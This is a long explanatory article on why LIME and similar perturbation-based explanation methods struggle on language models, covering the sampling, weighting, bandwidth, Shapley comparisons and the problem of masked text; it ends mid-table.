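# Why LIME and similar perturbation-based explanations struggle on language models

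## How LIME explains a prediction about a text

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple surrogate model, usually a linear one, to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. For a film review that a classifier labels negative, they might show that "dull" counted heavily towards the label and "the" hardly at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and it became one of the most popular methods of its kind. Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025 in their survey of its variants, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

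LIME works on images and tables as well as text. For text, it makes altered copies of the original by removing some of the words, and this step causes problems with language models.

### Explaining a model from the outside

LIME treats the model as a black box, so it needs only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Outsiders have only this access to many commercial language models, because companies offer them through an API, an interface that takes in a text and returns an answer. Closed models do not expose their weights or internal activations, and *LEX-EC* (2026), a framework for auditing such models, lists LIME among the common ways of studying them. Outsiders cannot use methods that need gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. This has left altering the input as the main way to explain an output, as Picov and Goru note in *RoPE-LIME* (2026).

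Ribeiro and colleagues had the broader aim of showing people a model's reasons so that they could decide whether to rely on it, since a model can score well on test data for bad reasons. They promised a method that explains "any classifier or regressor in a faithful way", with explanations short enough for a person to take in. Their standard was local fidelity, which meant that the surrogate should match the model's behaviour near the input being explained, even if it would be badly wrong elsewhere.

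The main text example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows why the method is appealing. The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard choice at the time, trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained after many such accidental words were removed, did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no machine learning expertise were good at picking the classifier that generalised better when they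 saw explanations from both side by side.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested fidelity more directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on both book and DVD reviews.

These are good results, but every text model in the experiments ignored word order. Most used a bag of words, a record of which words occur and how often, and one used an average of word vectors. Such a model handles a review with half its words removed like any other short review. A language model processes words in sequence, and the 2016 experiments don't show how it responds to a text with many words missing.

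### From a text to a list of coefficients

In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe how the standard software processes a text. It splits the text into words and lists the $d$ distinct ones. It then draws a mask vector of $d$ ones and zeros that records which words to keep (1) and which to remove (0). To draw the mask, LIME picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$ uniformly at random, then picks $s$ of the distinct words to remove, also uniformly at random. On average, this removes slightly more than half of the distinct words, and one draw in $d$ removes them all.

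Each mask vector $z_i$ yields an altered text $x_i$, called a perturbation. The software sends $x_i$ to the model and records the output $f(x_i)$, normally the probability of the class that the user wants explained. By default, it uses 5,000 samples. Trying every mask is feasible only for very short texts, since a text with just thirty distinct words has more than a billion possible masks.

Perturbations close to the original should count for more. LIME measures closeness by the cosine distance between the mask vector and a vector of ones, which stands for the full text. For a perturbation that lacks $s$ words this distance is $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$, and the weight is

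$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The setting $\nu$ is the bandwidth, or kernel width, which decides how fast the weight falls as words disappear. The perturbations together with their weights form the neighbourhood of the original text. According to the documentation of the LIME package the default bandwidth for text is 25. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that the code multiplies the distance by 100, so 25 in the software is $\nu=0.25$ in the formula. (The figure of 0.75 that Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give as the default in *LIME-LLM* matches a constant in the software's rule for tables.)

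The last computation is a weighted ridge regression. LIME looks for the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\left(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 .$$

The first term, the loss, is the squared gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, weighted so that perturbations closest to the original text count most. The second term penalises large coefficients. The penalty's default strength is $\lambda=1$, which hardly matters when 5,000 samples are used to fit coefficients for a few dozen words, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave the penalty out of their analysis.

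LIME shows the user a list of words with their coefficients, by default at most ten, in order of absolute size. Each coefficient is an attribution, and a positive one means that the word's presence raised the output across the neighbourhood. The 2016 paper used a slightly different method, choosing the words by lasso, a regression that forces most coefficients to zero, and then fitting the chosen ones by least squares. The software also reports $R^2$, the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

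By default, the LIME package removes every occurrence of a word at once. In "the plot was good but the ending was not good", it removes both instances of "good" together and gives them one coefficient. With `bow=False`, LIME treats each position separately and replaces the word with the string UNKWORDZ instead of deleting it. According to the documentation, this setting is only for classifiers that use word order, as language models do. Some later toolkits, including DIANNA's *lime_text* and ferret, mask words by default. Two people who report running LIME on the same sentence may therefore have given the model quite different texts.

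### A worked sentence

This example uses the review "not very good" and a sentiment classifier that outputs the probability that a text is positive. The outputs below are invented, but the weights follow from the formula with the default bandwidth.

| Mask (not, very, good) | Text sent to the classifier | Output (invented) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | not very good | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 1 | very good | 0.95 | 0.76 |
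| 1, 0, 1 | not good | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1, 0 | not very | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 1 | good | 0.90 | 0.24 |

With only five samples, the ridge penalty would outweigh the data, so we set $\lambda=0$. The weighted fit has an intercept of 1.14 and coefficients of −0.82 for "not", −0.02 for "very" and −0.19 for "good". For "very good", the surrogate gives 1.14 − 0.02 − 0.19 = 0.93, close to the 0.95 in the table.

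As expected, "not" lowers the score. The coefficient for "good" is surprisingly negative because the only one of the five texts without the word, "not very", scores higher than the full sentence.

Three masks are missing from this small draw. Suppose the classifier gives 0.35 for "not" alone, 0.50 for "very" alone and 0.50 for an empty text. A default run of 5,000 samples would include each of these masks many times, and the coefficients would settle near −0.54 for "not", +0.10 for "very" and +0.09 for "good". The coefficient for "good" changes sign, and the surrogate now gives about 0.35 for the full sentence, whereas the classifier's output, which it is meant to explain, was 0.10.

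Some predictions suit a linear surrogate better than others. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* describes a decision tree that flags the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam with probability 0.99. Across five altered copies of the comment, the probability stays at 0.99 in the two that keep "channel!" and drops to 0.17 in the three that omit it. LIME correctly attributes the prediction entirely to that word. Negation is harder for a linear surrogate because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present, and language models are useful because they capture dependencies of this kind.

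### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

LIME belongs to a family of methods that Covert, Lundberg and Lee call removal-based explanations in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). These methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they condense the results into one number per feature.

Leave-one-out, the simplest perturbation method, removes one word at a time and records the change in output, so a text of $d$ words needs only $d+1$ queries. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words in film reviews this way, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. If either of two words would be enough to support the prediction, removing just one changes little, so both look unimportant. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a method that removed words one by one did badly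 on decision trees for a similar reason, since changing a single feature often had no effect.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, go to the other extreme and consider every subset of words. The attribution of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right],$$

where $F$ is the full set of words and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ remain. In other words, it averages the effect of adding the word over all the orders in which one could assemble the text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among attributions that add up in LIME's linear fashion, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must sum to the actual prediction; a feature absent from the input must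 get zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its attribution must not fall. LIME's default weights do not guarantee the first or the third, and the 0.35 in the worked example is a breach of the first. The repair keeps LIME's regression but drops the penalty and changes the weights. A mask that keeps $k$ of $d$ words gets weight $(d-1)/\left[\binom{d}{k}k(d-k)\right]$, which is highest when nearly all or nearly none of the words remain.

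Applied to the invented outputs above, the methods give these attributions:

| Method | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, five masks | −0.82 | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | −0.54 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.85 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Shapley values | −0.49 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

"Not" has the same sign in all four rows, but the sign of "good" varies. This is because "good" lowers the score in this example when "not" is present and raises it when "not" is absent, not because of an arithmetic error. A single number cannot represent both effects, so its sign depends on which deletions a method includes and how heavily it weights them. Switching methods does not avoid broken text either, since each of them needs the model's output for texts like "not very".

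### Classifiers and models that write

So far we have assumed that the model returns one number per text. That fits a classifier built on a language model, such as BERT (a language model from 2018) trained further to label reviews as positive or negative. The classifier gives a probability to each answer in a short fixed list, so LIME applies without modification.

A model that writes text outputs a sequence of words, with no fixed list of alternatives, so the user of LIME must first decide what number the regression should predict. One choice is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when words are removed from the prompt. Another is the similarity between the original answer and the one the model writes for the altered prompt. Picov and Goru point out that the second choice adds noise, because a small change to a prompt can produce a very different answer, and that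 it requires the model to write a new answer for every perturbation. Most of the evidence on LIME and language models concerns classifiers and may not apply to models that write text.

### What a good explanation would be

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. The word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, so an explanation that gives it as the newsgroup classifier's reason for calling a text atheist is implausible. The explanation was still valuable, because the classifier did rely on that word. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who reads such an explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend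 may be worse off than with no explanation. The paper concludes that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. An explanation's agreement with the words that human annotators marked as important is therefore evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a neural network's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. A common one deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes, which means it, like LIME, runs the model on text damaged by deletions.

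Such a text is often an out-of-distribution input, of a kind that was rare or absent in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme case. Suppose a classifier learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an explainer replaces the word with a mask symbol. The symbol never occurred in the training data, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the model's design and random starting weights. An explanation that compares the word with the symbol therefore depends on them too, although a reader would expect it to reflect only what the model learned from data. Mihaila and colleagues give a milder, everyday example, in which deletion turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad".

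LIME therefore has three problems on language models. Deleting or masking words produces texts unlike the training data, so the output may change because the sentence is damaged rather than because the word is missing. Texts also have no natural measure of closeness, so the neighbourhood, and so the explanation, depends on the chosen distance measure and bandwidth. Finally, LIME's explanations can be unstable because it draws its masks at random. Two runs on the same sentence and model can disagree, although Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise".

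## What mathematical analysis shows about neighbourhoods in text

A local explanation needs a way to measure how near two inputs are, and for numbers the difference between them is such a measure. If a model predicts a flat's rent from its floor area, 71 square metres is closer to 70 than 80 is, and 70.1 is closer still. The difference can always be made smaller, and over a small enough range the outputs of a smooth model lie almost on a straight line. A local linear surrogate then has a well-defined quantity to estimate, the slope of that line.

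Choosing the size of the neighbourhood still takes care. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper simulated a wavy relationship between a single numeric input and the output, then applied LIME where the curve falls steeply. With a kernel width of 0.08, the surrogate had a slope of −4.5, which fits the curve there. With a width of 2, the slope was +0.64 because the surrogate was fitting the whole curve. We can tell the wide setting is wrong because the curve has a true slope at that point to compare against.

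Text does not vary continuously. There is no halfway point between a review that contains "not" and the same review without it. The smallest possible change is a whole word, or at best a character, and it may alter the meaning completely or not at all.

### Which texts are close to each other?

Take the sentence "The sequel is not better than the original", which has seven distinct words, and four texts that might count as its neighbours:

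| Candidate | Distinct words lost | Word edits needed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequel is not better than original | 1 | 2 | Same |
| The sequel is better than the original | 1 | 1 | Reversed |
| The original is not better than the sequel | 0 | 2 | A different claim |
| The original is at least as good | 4 | 6 | Same |

Word overlap gives the third candidate a distance of zero. Edit distance, the number of words to insert, delete or replace, ranks the second candidate closest, although that candidate reverses the meaning. Both measures rank the paraphrase farthest. A third option is to compare sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar vectors. A good embedding should rank the first and last candidates closest, but the ranking depends on the choice of embedding model.

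LIME weights each perturbed text by its word overlap with the original. In a text with seven distinct words, dropping either "the" or "not" removes one of them, so both perturbed texts get a weight of 0.96 at the default bandwidth. Mihaila and colleagues object that this measure misses similarity in meaning, and they average it with an embedding similarity to compute their weights.

Which of these measures is right depends on the question. Testing whether a classifier handles "not" properly requires the reversed sentence in the neighbourhood, while testing whether it treats two wordings of one opinion alike requires the paraphrase. LIME can produce only the first two candidates, because it deletes words and never reorders or replaces them. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) studied eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, and found none that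 swaps one discrete value for another. They concluded that the existing methods do not suit discrete inputs in general.

### How far the default neighbourhood reaches

LIME's weighting rule is simple enough to analyse exactly, as Mardaoui and Garreau did. A perturbation's weight depends only on the share of words removed, whichever words they are. At the default bandwidth, $\nu=0.25$, a text missing a quarter of its words gets a weight of 0.87. The weight falls to 0.50 with half the words removed, 0.14 with three quarters removed and 0.0003 for an empty text.

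These weights fall slowly, and the sampling rule supplies plenty of badly damaged texts. A text of 20 distinct words loses 10.5 of them on average. Combining the two rules gives the neighbourhood for such a text:

| Words missing (of 20) | Samples (of 5,000) | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 2–5 | 1,000 | 0.98 to 0.87 | 39% |
| 6–10 | 1,250 | 0.81 to 0.50 | 35% |
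| 11–20 | 2,500 | 0.42 to 0.0003 | 16% |

Only about 250 samples are missing exactly one word, and these are copies of 20 different texts. About half the total weight falls on texts missing more than a quarter of their words. After weighting, samples are missing an average of about six of their 20 words.

The neighbourhood also widens as texts get longer, because the weight depends on the share of words removed, not the number. A text of 100 distinct words that has lost 25 of them still gets a weight of 0.87. About 50 of the 5,000 samples for a text of this length would lack exactly one word, so more than half of the words would never be removed on their own.

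Kopper takes a more favourable view, calling LIME's sampling for text "already very local" because it only alters the text being explained. That is fair compared with tables, where LIME can draw samples from across the whole range of the data. It is also fair compared with a sampler that tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each word, which would remove exactly one word from a 20-word text only about once in 50,000 samples. But most people would not call a sentence missing six of its 20 words a near neighbour of the original.

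### What a coefficient averages over

With enough samples, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values that Mardaoui and Garreau derive in closed form. (Their guarantee needs far more samples for long texts and small bandwidths.) The full expression is hard to read, but it simplifies when the bandwidth is very large, so that all samples count equally, and the text is long:

$$\beta_j\approx 3\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid w_j\in x\right]-\frac{3}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid w_k\in x\right].$$

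Here $\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid w_j\in x]$ is the model's average output over the altered texts that keep word $j$. The sum divided by $d$ is the mean of these averages over all the words. A word therefore gets a high coefficient if the model's output is higher, on average, when that word is kept than when a typical word is kept.

The factor of 3 corrects for the fact that words tend to survive together in the samples. Each word survives in about half of them. But if one word has survived, the sample probably lost few words, so the chance that another has also survived rises to two thirds. Suppose the model outputs 1 when "dull" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over texts that keep "dull" and about 2/3 over texts that keep some other word. The difference is only 1/3, so multiplying by 3 gives "dull" the correct coefficient of 1.

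The averages are taken over incomplete texts, and even those that keep word $j$ lack a third of the original's words on average. The coefficient for "good" in a 20-word review therefore describes the word's effect across thousands of partial reviews, most of them missing several words, rather than its effect in the full review. These effects are the same if the model adds up separate contributions from each word, but they can differ if the effect of "good" depends on the words around it, as in "not very good".

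### What changes with the bandwidth

In one experiment on Yelp reviews, Mardaoui and Garreau tracked the coefficient of the word "came" as they varied the bandwidth. It was negative near $\nu=0.1$ and positive above 0.2, so a user would conclude that "came" raised the score at the default of 0.25 but lowered it in a narrower neighbourhood near 0.1. They write that they know of "no principled way of choosing" the bandwidth, and that the default seems unsatisfactory in many respects.

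The invented outputs for "not very good" behave in the same way. The coefficients below assume many samples and no ridge penalty:

| Bandwidth | not | very | good | Surrogate's output for the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | −0.38 | +0.10 | +0.22 | 0.48 |
| Default (0.25) | −0.54 | +0.10 | +0.09 | 0.35 |
| Shrinking towards 0 | −0.85 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row equals the leave-one-out attributions. As the bandwidth shrinks, the fit comes to depend only on the original text and the texts with one word removed. These are $d+1$ texts for $d+1$ unknowns, so the surrogate fits them all exactly. The last row is also the only one in which the surrogate reproduces the classifier's output of 0.10.

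A very small bandwidth still has drawbacks, because leave-one-out misses words that can stand in for one another and is sensitive to small changes in the model's outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares how far attributions can move, in the worst case, when the outputs for all possible masks change. With $d$ words, the factor is $\sqrt{d+1}$ for leave-one-out, the highest in a broad family of methods, and $\sqrt{2/d}$ for Shapley values. For 20 words, the factors are 4.6 and 0.32.

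In practice the ridge penalty causes a different failure. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used the tabular version of LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine measurements. At the default width of 0.75 it returned an ordinary explanation. At 0.1 almost all the weight fell on the original wine. Slopes can't be estimated from a single point, so the penalty shrank every coefficient to zero. Raising the width to 100 gave non-zero coefficients again, but in a different order of importance.

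*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced the zeros to the penalty. When the weights are tiny, the weighted squared errors add up to almost nothing, so the sum of error and penalty is smallest when every coefficient is close to zero. The paper studied images, where LIME hides segments of a picture and uses a different formula for the weights than it does for text. With 20 segments and the default width, a picture with one segment hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with half its segments hidden gets about $10^{-70}$.

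LIME for text is far from this point at its default setting, where a text missing one of its 20 words has a weight of 0.99. The problem would start at around $\nu=0.01$, where such a text has a weight of 0.04 and the dozen samples that lack only a given word have a combined weight of about 0.5. That is less than the penalty's strength of 1, so most of the coefficient disappears, and at $\nu=0.005$ all of it does.

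Gaudel and colleagues fix the problem by drawing samples close to the original. For an image, their method fades a segment slightly towards black instead of hiding it, and as the fading becomes weaker, the coefficients approach the model's gradient. On one set of time series, this raised the $R^2$ for a deep network from 0.44 to 0.87. But the method needs inputs that can vary continuously, and they state that it "cannot be defined for text data". One could fade the vectors that a language model computes for each word, but that requires access to the model's internals.

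Their results also suggest that no single bandwidth works for every input. For three time series given to the same network, the best bandwidths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression, the same bandwidth was best for all three, as one would expect of a simpler model.

Kopper proposes taking the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. This worked on simulated data, but for many of the days examined in bicycle rental records, Kopper could not find a width that was both stable and local. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of a reasonable width as still under discussion. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in width can greatly change the coefficients on German credit data. It also points out that nobody knows the true local importance of a feature outside simulations, so the width cannot be tuned against it. These studies all used tabular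 data, where distance is better defined than in text.

### Models that LIME explains correctly

Mardaoui and Garreau also use this mathematics to prove that LIME gives sensible explanations of two kinds of simple text model, decision trees and linear models.

Their main example of a tree returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and otherwise returns 0. Since LIME's coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of the coefficients for each, one can break the tree into pieces. With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, it equals

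$$\text{food}+\text{about}\times\text{everything}-\text{food}\times\text{about}\times\text{everything}.$$

For a long text and a very large bandwidth, each word in a product of $p$ words gets a coefficient of $6/((p+1)(p+2))$. That is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each word in a pair and 0.3 for each word in a triple. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "about" and "everything" each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. All other words get values near zero. These values summarise the tree reasonably well, since the word that can decide the outcome alone gets the largest one.

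Leave-one-out does much worse here. In a review that contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so all three get a score of zero. LIME detects them because it also uses texts with several words missing. This is an advantage of a wide neighbourhood, and users lose it when they shrink the bandwidth to make the explanation more local.

In 100 default runs on a review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients clustered around the predicted values. For the same tree on a review, bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35 slightly changed the sizes of the coefficients but not their order, so bandwidth matters much less for this tree than it did for "came".

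The linear models in the analysis work on TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection as a whole, and the software scales each document's values so that their squares sum to 1. For a linear model that multiplies the value of word $j$ by $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j,$$

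where $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value in the original. This is the word's true contribution, $\lambda_j\phi_j$, enlarged by about a third. The enlargement comes from the deletions. When other words disappear, the scaling raises the values of those that remain, so each surviving word has more influence in a fragment than in the full text. The factor is the same for every word, which means that the ranking and the signs are right. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but the predictions also matched runs at the default. At 0.05 they were too large.

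LIME for tabular data provably gives a coefficient of zero to any feature that the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, and their formulas rule it out. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 only if two particular words are both present. In a text of 20 distinct words, with all samples weighted equally, each of the other 18 words gets a coefficient of about −0.003, which is not zero but is too small to mislead anyone.

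Neither kind of model resembles a language model, because the trees use only whether words are present and the linear models use only how often they occur. The proofs show that LIME's procedure is sound for simple models, which is a minimum requirement for trusting it on any others.

### What LIME computes for an attention-based model

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) bring the analysis closer to modern language models such as BERT, which are transformers built from layers of attention. An attention layer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a value vector and computes a weighted average of these vectors. The weights are positive, sum to 1 and depend on the text. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

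The model in the analysis has one attention layer followed by one linear layer that produces a score, and a positive score means a positive review. LIME replaces removed words with the token [UNK], which stands for an unknown word. For a model with a single head, the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\frac{3}{2}\,W\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\right).$$

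Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention that the word receives in the original text, $v_t$ is its value vector and $W$ is the final linear layer. The symbols with $h$ are the corresponding quantities for [UNK] at the same position, with its attention computed as if every position held [UNK]. If the model has several heads, the result is the average of the expression over them.

The formula shows one advantage of LIME over attention weights, which many researchers have used as explanations. Attention weights are never negative and leave out whatever the model does afterwards. LIME can distinguish a word that lowers the score from one that raises it, and its coefficients also reflect the later computation. If the final layer cancels a word's value vector, the word's own term in LIME's coefficient is zero, however much attention the word received.

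The analysis also shows that LIME's explanation depends on the vector for [UNK], because LIME compares each word with [UNK] rather than with the word's absence. A word whose attention and value resemble those of [UNK] gets a coefficient near zero even if it contributes to the score. Lopardo and colleagues therefore call for choosing the replacement token carefully.

The approximation matched LIME's output closely on a negative review with 71 distinct words. However, the proof assumes that all the tokens are different and that the document is long but fills only a small part of the model's maximum input length. The model fills the remaining positions with padding, which receives attention like any other token. Because the padding takes up most of the attention, replacing one word hardly changes the weights of the others, and the model is close to additive. The theorem does not cover models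 that exclude padding from attention or stack many layers with further non-linear steps between them, as practical language models generally do.

### What a list of word weights cannot express

A linear surrogate has no term for combinations of words. If a model outputs 1 only when "not" and "good" are both present, the surrogate gives each word a coefficient of 0.5 in the limit of a long text and a very large bandwidth. It gives the same two coefficients for a model in which each word independently contributes 0.5. The intercepts and $R^2$ would differ, but someone reading only the list of words and their coefficients could not tell the two models apart.

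Negation gives a stranger result. Suppose a model scores a text +1 if it contains "good" without "not", −1 if it contains both, and 0 if "good" is absent. In the same limit, LIME gives "not" a coefficient of −1 and "good" a coefficient of exactly 0. Yet the score is nonzero only when "good" is present, and "not" has no effect by itself. At the default bandwidth and with 20 distinct words, "good" gets about −0.29, which makes it look mildly negative.

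LIME also cannot measure the effect of word order, because every perturbation keeps the surviving words in their original order. A model that correctly interprets "The sequel is not better than the original" and a model that ignores word order could return the same outputs for every masked version of that sentence. LIME would then give identical explanations for both models, even though their outputs would differ if "sequel" and "original" were swapped.

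When a surrogate cannot match the model everywhere, the choice of neighbourhood determines where it fails. Han and colleagues state this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Even the best linear surrogate has some largest error across all inputs, and any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error at least that large in some other neighbourhood. The proof builds the second neighbourhood around a badly predicted input, so the theorem describes a worst case and does not show how much an explanation would change between two sensible choices, such as bandwidths of 0.2 and 0.3. It does explain why two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction without either being wrong.

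Transformers may be especially hard to describe in this way. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot behave as a sum of word scores, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. The main argument uses repeated words. If the text grows from "perfect" to "perfect perfect" to "perfect perfect perfect", an additive model's score would rise by the same amount each time. The transformer's output stays the same, because attention takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many there are.

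The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in a real transformer and would let it distinguish these texts. To check whether this matters, Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified models on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum of word scores. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave nearly constant outputs as "perfect" was repeated more times.

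For LIME, the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. It concerns an exact match on all possible texts, whereas LIME needs only an approximate match on the fragments of one text. A more direct test is to remove words and see how well an explanation predicts the change in output. Leemann and colleagues ran this test with up to ten random tokens removed, comparing LIME and other standard methods with their own surrogate, SLALOM. It gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and predicts the log odds of the positive class as

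$$F=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A token's importance determines how much it outweighs its neighbours. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it would make a text positive on its own but hardly matters next to other words. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best competing method. LIME and the other linear surrogates had similar errors, which suggests they were all close to the lowest error possible with one number per word.

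An explanation can predict the size of effects poorly and still rank words well. Leemann and colleagues also added words to a text in the order that each explanation ranked them and measured how quickly the prediction recovered (lower scores are better). On BERT, LIME scored 0.024 and SLALOM 0.023, but on GPT-2, LIME scored 0.230 and SLALOM 0.050.

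## Measurements of language models on masked and deleted text

LIME fits its surrogate to the model's outputs for altered texts, so even a perfect fit is only as informative as those outputs. If a language model's response to "plot was but ending" has little to do with how it processes whole sentences, the explanation will describe the wrong behaviour. The response depends on how many words are missing, what replaces them and whether the model was trained on text with such gaps.

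### What can take the place of a missing word

A bag-of-words classifier has a natural way to represent a missing word, which is a count of zero. Any text lacks most of the vocabulary, so zeros are also what the classifier meets most often in training. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and has no equivalent, so the person running LIME has to choose a substitute. The options for removing "surprisingly" from "The plot was surprisingly dull" are:

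| Replacement | What the model receives | Do later words keep their positions? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | The plot was dull | No | Text only |
| [MASK] | The plot was [MASK] dull | Yes, with one mask per token removed | A model that has this token |
| [UNK] | The plot was [UNK] dull | Yes, with one [UNK] per token removed | A model that has this token |
| UNKWORDZ | The plot was UNKWORDZ dull | Usually not | Text only |
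| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros in place of the word's own | Yes | Internals |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but no other token can draw on "surprisingly" | Yes | Internals |

Deletion, the default in LIME, sometimes produces normal English. Deleting "surprisingly" from "The plot was surprisingly dull" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "dull" leaves the incomplete "The plot was surprisingly". Deletion also shifts every later word to an earlier position, so the model combines those words with different positional embeddings. LIME leaves the spaces on both sides of the deleted word. BERT's tokeniser discards the extra space, while GPT-2's turns it into an additional token.

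The string UNKWORDZ, which LIME inserts when the user sets `bow=False`, suits classifiers with a fixed list of words, because they ignore anything not on the list. A language model's tokeniser splits the string into fragments. If it produces four, masking ten words adds forty meaningless tokens. Anchors, a later explanation method by LIME's inventors, uses the same string by default. When Hase and colleagues tested Anchors, they replaced this default with blocked attention.

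In pretraining, BERT's developers hid some tokens behind [MASK] and trained the model to guess them, so [MASK] marks a gap to fill. [UNK] stands for text that the tokeniser cannot represent, which is rare in English. Neither token normally appears when someone fine-tunes BERT to classify reviews.

The last two options in the table change the model's computation rather than the text, so they don't work through an ordinary API. A zero embedding is a vector that no real token has. Blocked attention sets the word's entry in the attention mask to 0, and the model rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to 1. Training does include blocked positions, because developers pad short texts to a common length and block the padding, but that padding sits at one end of a text rather than in the middle of a sentence.

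Most models that write text have no token for a gap. They learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it, which are always intact. Their attention cannot reach later tokens, so training needs no placeholder for the words they have to predict.

Researchers who want to mask words for a model without a mask token have to use a token meant for something else. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, did this for 50 open models. They preferred the token for unknown words, which Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B have. For many of the Qwen models they used a padding token that also marks the end of a document, and for Qwen3 8B and 14B a padding token meant for images. *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for large language models, masks words with whitespace characters. Runs of spaces are common in training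 data, but mostly in tables and code, where they indicate layout.

### How much accuracy classifiers lose

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured the damage from masking and deleting text on three classifiers built from BERT. One labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST), another decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI), and the third judges answers to questions about a paragraph (MultiRC).

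| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
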